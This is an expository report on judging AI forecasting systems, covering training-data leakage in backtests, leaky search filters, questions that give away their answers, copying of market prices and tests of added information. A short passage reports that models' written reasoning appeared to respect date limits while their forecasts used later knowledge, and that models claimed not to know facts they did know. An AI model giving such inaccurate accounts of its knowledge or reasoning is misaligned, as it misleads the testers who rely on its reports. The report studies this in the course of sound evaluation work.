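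Gao and colleagues call the combined probability of "up" and "down" the model's Lookahead Propensity. It averaged about 0.88 for share prices in 2020, but stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024, after the model's December 2023 knowledge cutoff. They also checked whether the model's memory of outcomes affected its forecasts, using 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023. The model's reading of a headline predicted the next day's return better where the Lookahead Propensity was high. A one standard deviation increase in Lookahead Propensity strengthened the relationship by about 32%. In a second test, which used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending, the figure was 12%. Neither effect was significant after the cutoff. These percentages are good evidence of leakage, but they do not measure what share of the model's apparent skill comes from it.

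Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not reliably keep that knowledge out of its forecasts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a 52% gap in Brier score when models only pretend not to know the outcomes. The models' written reasoning often appeared to respect the date limit even when their forecasts reflected later knowledge, which limits what a tester can learn by reading it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes dating each factual claim in a forecast's explanation. This would catch a model that cites a closing price from after the date limit, but it would help less when later knowledge affects the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

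Models' reports of what they remember are also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy and found that they correctly answered many questions after responding that they did not know the answers. The Lookahead Propensity has the same weakness, because it treats "unknown" as a sign that the model has no memory of the outcome. A stricter check would force the model to choose an answer and count how often it was right.

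A developer's stated cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model's training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o a cutoff of October 2023, and the model answered that it had no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues prompted it with a cutoff of November 2023 instead, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They caution that this could have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The release date is a safer limit, since the model's weights can't contain anything published later. But a developer can still add newer facts to the standing instructions that accompany every question.

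### Search results from after the forecast date

A backtest also has to restrict the forecaster's searches to pages that existed on the forecast date, which testers often do with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages from before each question opened and used a language model to grade almost 39,000 results. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

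The leaks had several causes. For a question about whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile before 2024, the date filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war made it easy to infer that no war had started before 2024.

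To measure how leaks affect accuracy, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. A model that saw only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than always saying 50%. When it saw only the pages with strong leaks, about five per question, it scored 0.108. The gap between these scores exaggerates the distortion in a typical backtest, because every question had a leaked answer and the second test left out the clean pages. But it shows that a few leaky pages can make a forecaster with almost no skill look excellent.

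Leakage is less common for recent questions, because web pages have had less time to change. For questions that opened in 2021, 46% of Google's results contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. But testing only on recent questions gives up the long history that makes backtests attractive.

A search engine can leak information about later events even when every page is authentic and correctly dated, because it ranks old pages with today's algorithms. Filtering pages by their content would not remove this kind of leak. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although few people outside the field would have associated it with the city then. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works.

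Filters can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Suppose an article wrongly predicted that a government would survive, and its editors later added a note that the government had fallen. A filter that discards the page removes the leak, but it also removes a mistaken argument that would have misled the forecaster.

### Questions that give away their own answers

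In 2025, a tester might include in a backtest the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which was reasonable to ask in 2021 and had a known answer by 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no". A forecaster could therefore deduce the answer from the test's date, without any information about the Queen's health.

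Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published test sets. One set, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A question like that can resolve by January 2024 only if the answer is "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early like this, and at least 10% of those in another set were trivial for the same reason.

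These percentages are small because most questions in those sets had short deadlines. For slow questions, the problem could affect the whole test. Suppose a tester in 2026 collected resolved questions of the form "Will country X have a coup before 2035?" All of them would have the answer "yes", and a forecaster that always said 100% would get a perfect score. Testers can avoid this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed, so that either answer was possible. This rules out almost any question with a ten-year horizon written in the past ten years.

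Testers who run short of questions sometimes use a language model to write new ones from old news reports. These reports mostly describe things that happened, often in such detail that a question about them gives away the answer. For example, one question in a published set was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the wording of such questions, without giving it any news. It chose the right one of four answers up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On ordinary yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the same method was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

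A set of coup questions written from news reports would have the same bias. It would include too many countries where soldiers attempted a coup and too few where nothing happened, so a forecaster that exaggerates the risk everywhere would score well.

### Measuring leakage and correcting the score

A common way to check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff and treat a fall as a warning. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check raises false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training text could not have contained the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to the crowd.

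Accuracy can also decline because background knowledge goes out of date. Training text that ends in December is a good guide to the world in January and a worse one by June. The resulting advantage on earlier questions is legitimate, but it produces the same gradual decline as leakage. Steady accuracy across the cutoff doesn't rule out leakage either, since leakage could be raising scores on older questions that the model would otherwise forecast less well. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone, however many there are, cannot separate skill, fresh background knowledge and leakage.

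They also show why faint memories matter. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome, and call that fraction w. The reduction in the Brier score on that question is:

Reduction = honest squared error × w × (2 − w)

If a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome gives 30% to an event that happens, the squared error is 0.49. If a model's memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway from 30% to 100%, the forecast becomes 65% and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.1225.

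The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most on surprising outcomes, where the error without leakage is large, and this is a problem for backtests of rare events. The forecaster in the earlier example who gives every country a 2% chance of a coup has a Brier score of 0.0196 and an unadjusted Brier Index of 86. If leakage moved each of these forecasts halfway to the outcome, the Brier score would fall to 0.0049 and the index would rise to 93. The forecaster with real skill at picking out risky countries scored only 86.3, so even partial knowledge of which governments fell would raise the index far more than that skill did.

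To measure leakage, a tester needs something from outside the backtest. One option is a precisely known cutoff. A model's background knowledge fades gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there suggests leakage in the questions just before it. The other option is a second model that could not have seen any of the outcomes but whose background knowledge goes out of date at a similar rate. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.16 after it, while the second model's worsens from 0.13 to 0.15 on the same questions. The second model's change of 0.02 estimates the ordinary decline. The remaining 0.04 of the tested model's change is leakage, so its corrected score for the earlier period is 0.14.

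The comparison model has to be well matched. A better-matched comparison showed no significant leakage in one model, but the estimated leakage rose to 0.055 when Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Researchers tested methods for detecting leaks by planting some. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The method based on a sudden change detected the leak at the right date but estimated its effect at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. Part of the difference arose because the planted documents mostly reported that events had not happened, which made the model lean towards "no" on later questions too.

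Among current models, they found one clear sign of leakage, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its score suddenly worsened by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made live. The estimate depended on just 60 questions from before the cutoff. Given the overstatement in the planted test, deducting 0.078 from all of GPT-5.5's backtest scores would be a mistake.

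Five other models showed signs of leakage in the simple before-and-after comparison but no significant leakage after adjustment. This is only partly reassuring, because the tests could reliably detect only leakage larger than roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench was 0.02 in October 2025, so the tests could easily miss leakage large enough to reverse a ranking like that.

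### How much skill survives in stock prediction

The cleanest way to keep later events out of a model is to train it only on text from before a given date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DATEDGPT* for twelve small models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They asked the models whether each of 61,290 news headlines was good or bad for a company's share price. In the fair test, each year's headlines went to a model trained only on text up to the previous year. In the leaky test, all the headlines went to the model with the 2024 cutoff. They repeated the comparison with other researchers' date-limited models, including a larger family called PIT.

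The table shows the rise in the next day's return, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), associated with a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the model's signal.

| Model | Fair test | Leaky test | Share of the leaky result that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 | 14% |
| DatedGPT, untuned | 4.9 | 5.9 | 17% |
| PIT, tuned to follow instructions | 5.9 | 9.7 | 39% |
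| PIT, untuned | 29.6 | 32.7 | 9% |

Most of the apparent skill remained in the fair tests, and all of these results were statistically significant. A portfolio based on the best DatedGPT signal also kept most of its performance. Its Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with variability, was 3.20 in the fair test and 3.65 in the leaky one. A third model family, ChronoGPT, performed poorly in both tests and showed no consistent pattern.

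Performance fell by 4.7 basis points when Yan and colleagues removed the leak. They also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which measures how well the difference between the leaky and fair signals predicts returns in a regression that also includes the fair signal. The premium is not the fall in performance, so it doesn't show that nearly all of the skill was false.

These results may understate the problem for commercial systems. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, so it can store far less detail about individual companies than the largest models can. Leakage may also be worse when forecasting a war, whose outcome would appear in thousands of later articles, than when predicting a share's next-day move from a headline. The study is strong evidence that leakage need not account for all of a model's success, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how much leakage inflates another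 system's results.

Retraining a large model for each date would be very expensive, so some researchers try to suppress its later knowledge. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) propose a method called FinCAD in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*. The model receives the same request twice, once with the financial data and once with only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out memorized information. FinCAD then subtracts part of the second response from the first, word by word. It subtracts more when the model is unusually confident about that company on that date.

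In a simulation covering 2010 to 2020, the model Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 by trading Nvidia shares. With FinCAD it made only $237,000. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD made no difference. We would expect this pattern if FinCAD were removing memories. But holding the shares from 2010 to 2020 would have produced $1,379,000, more than either version, so the drop doesn't measure how much profit came from leaked information.

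A more useful test is whether a corrected backtest identifies the models that do well later. Across eleven models, the average rank correlation between results for 2010–2020 and for 2025 rose from 0.779 to 0.846 with FinCAD. Two simpler remedies lowered the correlation, to 0.547 for hiding company names and to 0.482 for telling the models more firmly not to use later knowledge.

The improvement from FinCAD is modest and was measured on eleven models, in one later year, with one run per condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes the bias only partly. They tested only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method also needs the model's internal score for every possible next word, which many commercial services don't provide. It can damage reasoning too, and one model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 21 percentage points.

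Other corrections have similar trade-offs. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) steers a large model with two small ones, one trained on the knowledge to remove and the other on the knowledge to keep. The method takes little compute, but it can become unstable if the small models are set up for a different answer format. *TEMPO* (2026) trains the model itself to use only information from before a given date, and reduced measured leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. These methods all make a backtest on old events less misleading, but none makes it equivalent to a test on events the model could not have seen.

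### The AIA Forecaster's backtest

In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported a careful backtest in which the AIA Forecaster equalled superforecasters on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. Its Brier score was 0.108, and the superforecasters' was 0.111. Stadie co-wrote both this paper and the study of leakage above.

The developers built a system to detect later information in the search results and found it in 1.65% of them. The share of questions affected could be much higher, because a forecaster reads many results for each question. If it read 60 and the leaks fell at random, about 63% of questions would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share may be much lower, and many of the leaks may be harmless. In the audit of Google results, on the 93 questions with an answer available, fewer than about 3% of pages revealed it, yet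 a model that read only those pages had a Brier score of 0.129.

A buyer can ask how much leakage it would take to change the conclusion. To hide a true gap of 0.02 between the system and the superforecasters, leaks would have to eliminate an error of 0.25 on 8% of the questions. A buyer can't tell whether this happened from the reported leakage rate of 1.65% of search results. It would be more useful to know the share of questions with a serious leak and the score after removing those questions.

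Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, which is the best protection against leakage. Between 15 and 26 August 2025, the system forecast 64 questions from active prediction markets and had a Brier score of 0.100. No superforecasters took part, so the developers compared the system with market prices, but they said 64 markets were too few to tell which was more accurate. The score can't be compared directly with the backtest's 0.108 because the questions were different.

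The backtest is therefore good evidence that the AIA Forecaster was a strong system, but weaker evidence that it matched superforecasters. The live tests that found parity in 2026 involved other systems.

### A procedure for running a backtest

A buyer can prevent most of these problems, but each precaution shrinks the sample. Suppose an agency in December 2026 wants to test a coup forecaster built on a model released at the end of July, with a stated cutoff of January. The agency starts with 20 years of history, which covers 4,000 country-years and about 80 coups.

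Evaluators should first fix the exact model version, the prompts, the number of runs and any statistical correction, and record the model's training cutoff. If the developers tune the correction on past coups, those coups can't also count as test cases. Fixing the system doesn't rule out any other test cases at first, but the results apply only to that version, and after a major update the count of test cases starts again from zero.

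The agency should then keep only events from after the release date, and only questions whose deadlines have passed. This step removes by far the most data. Four months of data from 200 countries amount to 67 country-years, which would typically include one or two coups. If the agency instead started three months after the stated cutoff, it would have seven months of data and about two coups, with some risk that the model has seen the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues note that the usable period is shrinking, because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs.

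In a short test period, even thousands of questions may also depend on the same few events. In September 2024, a forecaster answering questions about US politics in 2025 could have treated one presidential candidate's victory as certain and adjusted every answer to fit. If it had guessed the winner correctly, it would have scored better than a forecaster that sensibly allowed for both results. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several test periods with different starting dates, which isn't possible for a model only four months old.

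The next step is to freeze the searchable archive, so that the forecaster sees only copies of pages saved before each forecast date. This limits the sample to dates and subjects for which someone saved enough pages. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen archives but did not test them, and a modern search engine can still leak the answer through its ranking of old pages. A simple keyword search avoids that leak but returns worse results. Switching search off would test a different product, because removing search in the AIA Forecaster's live test made the Brier score 3.6 times as high.

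The agency should also check whether accuracy drops suddenly at the cutoff, ideally with a clean model for comparison. Coups are too rare for this check, so the agency would have to use plentiful questions on other subjects, such as share prices or monthly counts of riots. These questions test where the model's memory ends, not how well it forecasts coups. Even a few hundred of them may miss leakage smaller than 0.05. If the sudden drop came later than the stated cutoff, the agency would have to start the backtest later and lose more events.

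Finally, the agency should confirm the result in a live test, where none of the backtest questions count towards the sample. Suppose the difference in squared error between the forecaster and a baseline has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. With 64 independent questions, the 95% margin around the average difference would be about ±0.037. Reducing it to ±0.01 would take about 860 questions. A forecaster that answers questions about next month's economic data could reach that number within a year. For coups it would take much longer, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

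## Whether an AI forecaster adds anything to the market price or the crowd

Many questions people ask AI forecasters already have a public forecast. On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. An AI forecaster that also returns 30% may be accurate, but its user could have got the same number from the market for free.

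Copying market prices also matters to users whose questions have no market, such as whether there will be a coup in a small country. A system can score well on a benchmark with the help of prices, but it won't have them for these questions. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in forecasting ability, particularly when someone extrapolates from a benchmark to fields without markets.

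### How a crowd's errors can reach an AI forecaster

Benchmarks often give AI forecasters the market price along with the question. In ForecastBench's main contest, each market question comes with a market price or crowd forecast that is usually ten days old. If traders are too optimistic about a ceasefire, a forecaster that starts from their price also starts out too optimistic.

A forecaster can also find the market price by searching. Bastani and colleagues noted that as models become more capable, they could look up prediction markets without being asked. To prevent this in their tests, Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest markets, but such a block still lets through news stories that quote the odds.

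A model can absorb crowd opinion in training, from millions of articles and posts by people who share the crowd's beliefs. Some developers also train on prices directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available estimate of true probabilities when it does not use outcomes. A model trained to match prices will also learn their biases, and blocking its access to market websites will not remove them.

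An AI forecaster can come close to the market price without seeing it, because good forecasters who read the same news tend to agree. In August 2025 the AIA Forecaster forecast 1,750 open markets, with prices left out of the prompt and market sites blocked. Turning on search reduced the average squared distance between its forecasts and the market prices from 0.091 to 0.052. The forecasts probably moved closer mainly because the AI was reading the same news as the traders.

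Shared mistakes are better evidence that a forecaster has copied the market. Suppose a market gives each of a thousand events a 10% chance and only 50 happen. A forecaster who had weighed the evidence independently would have no particular reason to say 10% too. But the mistakes have to be systematic. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, two perfect forecasters will both miss by 70 points without either copying the other.

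This complicates the best-known study of the subject, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and subtracted the outcome from each forecast to get its error. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models, and Spiro concluded that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise. Some of that correlation comes from luck in the outcomes, which affected all three models. The human crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.084, so unavoidable luck can account for at most about half of the models' squared error, which averaged between 0.16 and 0.18. On that rough calculation, models with unrelated mistakes could show a correlation of about 0.5. The models do seem to share mistakes, or to lack the same information, but the 0.77 figure overstates how much.

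Spiro also looked for signs that the models' mistakes came from people. Before ChatGPT's launch, when the Metaculus crowd could not have been copying it, the crowd overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points and of geopolitical events by 7. The models' figures were almost identical. Across five subject areas, the correlation between human and model bias was 0.87 (p = 0.053). This fits the idea that models learned human biases from text. However, the technology figure for people rests on 16 questions, and if unusually few of those events happened, anyone who answered the questions would seem to overestimate. The resemblance disappeared in questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch, though that change could easily be due to chance.

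It is plausible but unproven that AI forecasters absorb market or crowd forecasts through training. It is much easier to test whether they rely on a price included in the prompt. A buyer could show a system an altered price on half of its questions and measure how far its forecasts move.

### Copying on ForecastBench

In 2025 GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Two forecasters working independently from the same news would be very unlikely to agree that closely.

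In August 2026 Dominus compared forecasters on the benchmark with the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better once Dominus corrected for the lucky results expected in 527 tests.

Cassi AI's system and the 2024 superforecasters came closest to showing an advantage over the market. Their squared errors were lower than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 on average, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it already topped the same leaderboard. One or both may really be better than the market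 on these questions, but the evidence is weak.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to the forecasters. Dominus scored them against the market price on the day their forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in their prompts and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 rather than 0.084. The result is similar against the older price. A forecaster who copied it would have a Brier Index of 70.93 on market questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher.

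ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models, which have no search tools, on the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price raised their scores by a median of 15.66 index points. They scored about 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and about 68.1 with it. The price alone scored 70.93, so on average the models' adjustments to it made the forecasts less accurate.

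In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), 15 models without search also forecast less accurately than the market price on 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money market. For fairness, Douven compared each model with the price at that model's training cutoff. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were still nearly twice the market's on average.

The human forecasters also saw market prices, which came with all 90 market questions in the 2024 superforecaster session. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So when ForecastBench found parity between people and AI systems, both had access to market prices.

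Search makes a large difference. The table gives Alur and colleagues' results on 76 market questions from ForecastBench.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model without search, shown the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, not shown the price | 0.085 |
| Model with search, shown the price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price alone, even though it was shown that price. With search, it did better than the market even when it had not seen the price. This was a backtest on few questions, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but it suggests that a forecaster with good search can add information that the price doesn't contain. A buyer whose questions have no market should ask for the score in the fourth row, with market sites blocked, because the score in the last row depends on market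 information the buyer won't have.

### Overpriced long shots, overreaction and thin markets

Bettors at racetracks have long paid too much for longshots. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports the same pattern on Polymarket, where contracts on unlikely events cost more than they should. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) finds that the bias changes over time, so a fixed correction may not work for long. The bias matters especially for wars and coups, which are unlikely in most years.

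No study appears to have tested AI forecasters for this bias. The nearest evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark on Kalshi events that gave each model news and current prices. GPT-5's probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the market. GPT-5 evidently did not just reproduce the market's miscalibration, but the overall figure does not show how well calibrated it was on long shots.

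A direct test would take all the events that a market priced below 10% and compare the average price, the average AI forecast and the share that happened. Testers should run it on both the raw and final forecasts, because many systems end with a statistical correction that can sharply reduce low forecasts.

Overreaction to news is harder to establish because markets also underreact. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) summarises research finding that share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction after company news, a sign that they moved too little at first. Price moves without identifiable news tend to reverse.

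AI forecasters make both mistakes. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) tested the model Qwen3-32B in an experiment in which people had forecast a series of numbers over 40 rounds. When the model raised its forecast, it usually raised it too far, as the people had. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gives examples with real news. In one, a model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading headlines that US tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%.

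In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave small open models 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related news item. The models changed their forecasts much less than the human crowd did, and showing them the crowd's forecast did not measurably improve their results. But the study treated the crowd's changes as correct, so a model that sensibly ignored an overreaction would have scored worse. The models were also far smaller than those in the leading AI forecasters.

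An AI forecaster that could tell when the market had overreacted would be valuable. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 409 occasions when a large US company's shares fell at least 3% on bad news. Within 20 trading days, the shares had regained at least half of the day's fall in 47% of cases, and had at some point dropped a further 10% in 31%. One agent built on a Gemini model judged almost every fall an overreaction and bought after 96% of them. No agent's choices did better than buying after every fall.

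AI forecasters look most useful in thin markets, where few people trade and little money is at stake, so mistakes can persist because nobody gains much by correcting them. On ForecastBench's market questions, some of which come from play-money sites, the AIA Forecaster had a better Brier score than the market (0.075 against 0.097). On markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, the market did better (0.111 against 0.126). Some of the AIA Forecaster's lead on ForecastBench may come from news more recent than the market price, but the reversal is what we would expect if heavy trading removes the easy mistakes.

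### The Federal Reserve test

The markets on US interest-rate decisions are among the most closely watched in the world. In July 2026 the Financial Times published a comparison of how an AI forecasting system, market prices and superforecasters did on the Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, it was a backtest that controlled for the model's knowledge cutoff, and the AI system did as well as the market. Harford also reports that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on interest rates.

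The system's written reasoning suggests why they were level. For the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities among its starting points. Its agreement with those prices adds very little for an investor who already watches them.

Superforecasters reportedly did better than the market in September 2025, when they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%. The market price was in the low 90s, and the AI system was below 90% for a time. Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, presents this as superior judgement. There is some independent support from Joel Suss, a data journalist quoted on Good Judgment's website, who wrote for the Financial Times service Monetary Policy Radar that superforecasters had also beaten the market on these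 decisions in 2023 and 2024.

But the test covered only about 14 Federal Reserve decisions, because the Fed schedules just eight a year, and most were fairly predictable by the time of the meeting. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which the market's record on these decisions was flawless. If the market's favourite always wins, another forecaster can score better only by giving it a higher probability. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% lowers the squared error by 0.0064 when the event happens and raises it by 0.1536 when it does not, so one failure cancels the gains from 24 successes. Fourteen meetings are therefore too few to show whether the extra confidence is justified.

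Good Judgment's stronger example is from 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures prices swung sharply towards an end to interest rate rises, but superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An AI system that relied heavily on market trackers would probably have followed the futures, though nobody has published a test of this.

### Trading tests

A profit can show that a forecaster has information the market price doesn't reflect. Making a profit is a harder test than accuracy, because a forecaster that is only as accurate as the market will lose money to fees.

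In Prophet Arena, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, which is a statistical tie. Yang and colleagues then calculated how much each model would have got back if it had spent $1 on every market, buying whichever side was cheaper relative to its own forecast. GPT-5 would have got back 94 cents per dollar, and the other four models they highlight would have got back between 81 and 91 cents.

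Small errors on long shots can lose a lot of money under this rule. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, its contract costs 3 cents and the model forecasts 4%. The error adds only 0.0004 to the model's expected Brier score, but the rule spends the whole dollar on the contract and gets back 67 cents on average. Real traders can decline to bet when the gap between their forecast and the price is small, so the models may have had useful information despite the losses. About 76% of the events were sports, and the models date from 2025.

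Several leading models were more accurate than the market when they forecast well before an event, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached because prices reflected late news sooner. This is mildly encouraging for slow questions, although even the early forecasts were not made years ahead.

Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed Kalshi's trading records with realistic fees and found that fees and losing contracts can leave an agent that trades naively with a net loss. They tested one small language model on four episodes, so the result is better evidence about trading costs than about AI traders in general.

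Share trading offers far more data, but luck is harder to tell from skill because most shares rise together. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that AI agents can trade profitably in live markets and often beat a strategy of buying and holding. In its results, one agent design lost 38.7% trading Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because results vary so much between models, a single profitable run is weak evidence of skill.

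Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed past markets and released each headline to the agents only after the minute it was published. Wang divided each agent's return into the part that came from the overall market and common styles of share, such as fast-growing companies, and the remainder, called alpha. None of the 91 runs, which covered six models, produced statistically significant alpha. Market and style accounted for a median of 78% of the return. The agents' picks did no better than random shares from the same sector, and the agents earned just as much when they received no headlines.

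Wang's study of bad news also covered 598 earnings announcements, and no agent beat the simple rule of buying before every one. One Gemini-based agent gained 0.33% per announcement when it knew the company's name, but that gain came entirely from announcements before its training cutoff, through the same leakage that inflates other stock backtests. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26% per announcement.

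### Founders' profit claims

At a prediction-market conference in 2026, a founder told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one whose returns are designed not to depend on the overall market. Alexander believed them but published no audited records.

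Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi claim if the founder's story is complete. With fair bets and no borrowing, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, under any strategy. But the founder might have started many accounts and described only the best one, or added money along the way. The conference also attracted people with successes to report, and founders whose bots lost everything had less reason to talk about them.

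The stock-market claim is easier to explain by luck. Suppose the 25% came over one year, in a portfolio whose annual return typically varies by 15 percentage points. A manager with no skill would do that well about 5% of the time, so if 30 start-ups tried, we would expect one or two to match that return by luck.

An investor judging such a claim would need exchange statements for every account and strategy the company had run, including the ones it closed, with all deposits and fees. The statements should show how much of the profit came from a few events, because a hundred winning bets on one election are closer to one success than to a hundred. Comparing the bets with random ones in the same markets at the same times would also help. The best evidence would be a public record of new trades, begun before anyone knew their outcomes.

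Even a genuine trading profit may be weak evidence that an AI can forecast wars. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI traders do well partly because they can check hundreds of small markets a week, while a person would need hours to find one mispriced contract. The founder did not expect to repeat the Kalshi result, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Finding prices that others have neglected seems to be a real skill, but it is less useful to a ministry that needs the best possible answer to one question.

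### A test of whether the AI adds information

A buyer can check for added information without trading, and an AI forecaster can pass even if it is less accurate than the market. The buyer records the price and the AI's forecast at the same moment for many questions, waits for the outcomes, then fits a logistic regression:

Log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the market price + c × log-odds of the AI forecast

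If c is close to zero, the AI forecast adds no useful information to the price. If c is clearly positive, the buyer should combine the two. Suppose the fit gives a = 0, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3. With a market probability of 20% and an AI forecast of 40%, the combined forecast is about 23%.

Alur and colleagues ran a simpler version, which looked for the best weighted average of the two forecasts. On the heavily traded markets, the AIA Forecaster got a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and the market 0.67. This average had a Brier score of 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the AI's 0.126. This is the best evidence that an AI forecaster can add something to a good market price, although the gain is small. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so the interval may be too narrow.

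On the ForecastBench questions, the AI's forecast got a weight of 0.87 and the market price got 0.14. The price's weight was probably low because the AI's forecast already contained most of the price's information. The AI's score in this comparison, 0.075, matches that of the version that had seen the price. To test the AI independently of the price, the buyer should hide the price from it and block its access to market sites.

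The buyer should also fit the regression on one period, score it on a later one, and compare that score with the score of a regression that uses only the price. Without this comparison, the buyer could credit the AI forecaster with an improvement that came from correcting the price's own bias. To detect a gain as small as 0.005 in the Brier score, the buyer might need about 400 independent questions, assuming that the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.05. With fewer questions, an unclear value of c shows only that the test was too small.

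The result can also go out of date. As more AI systems trade, prices will increasingly include their forecasts, so c could fall even if the AI forecaster remains just as accurate.

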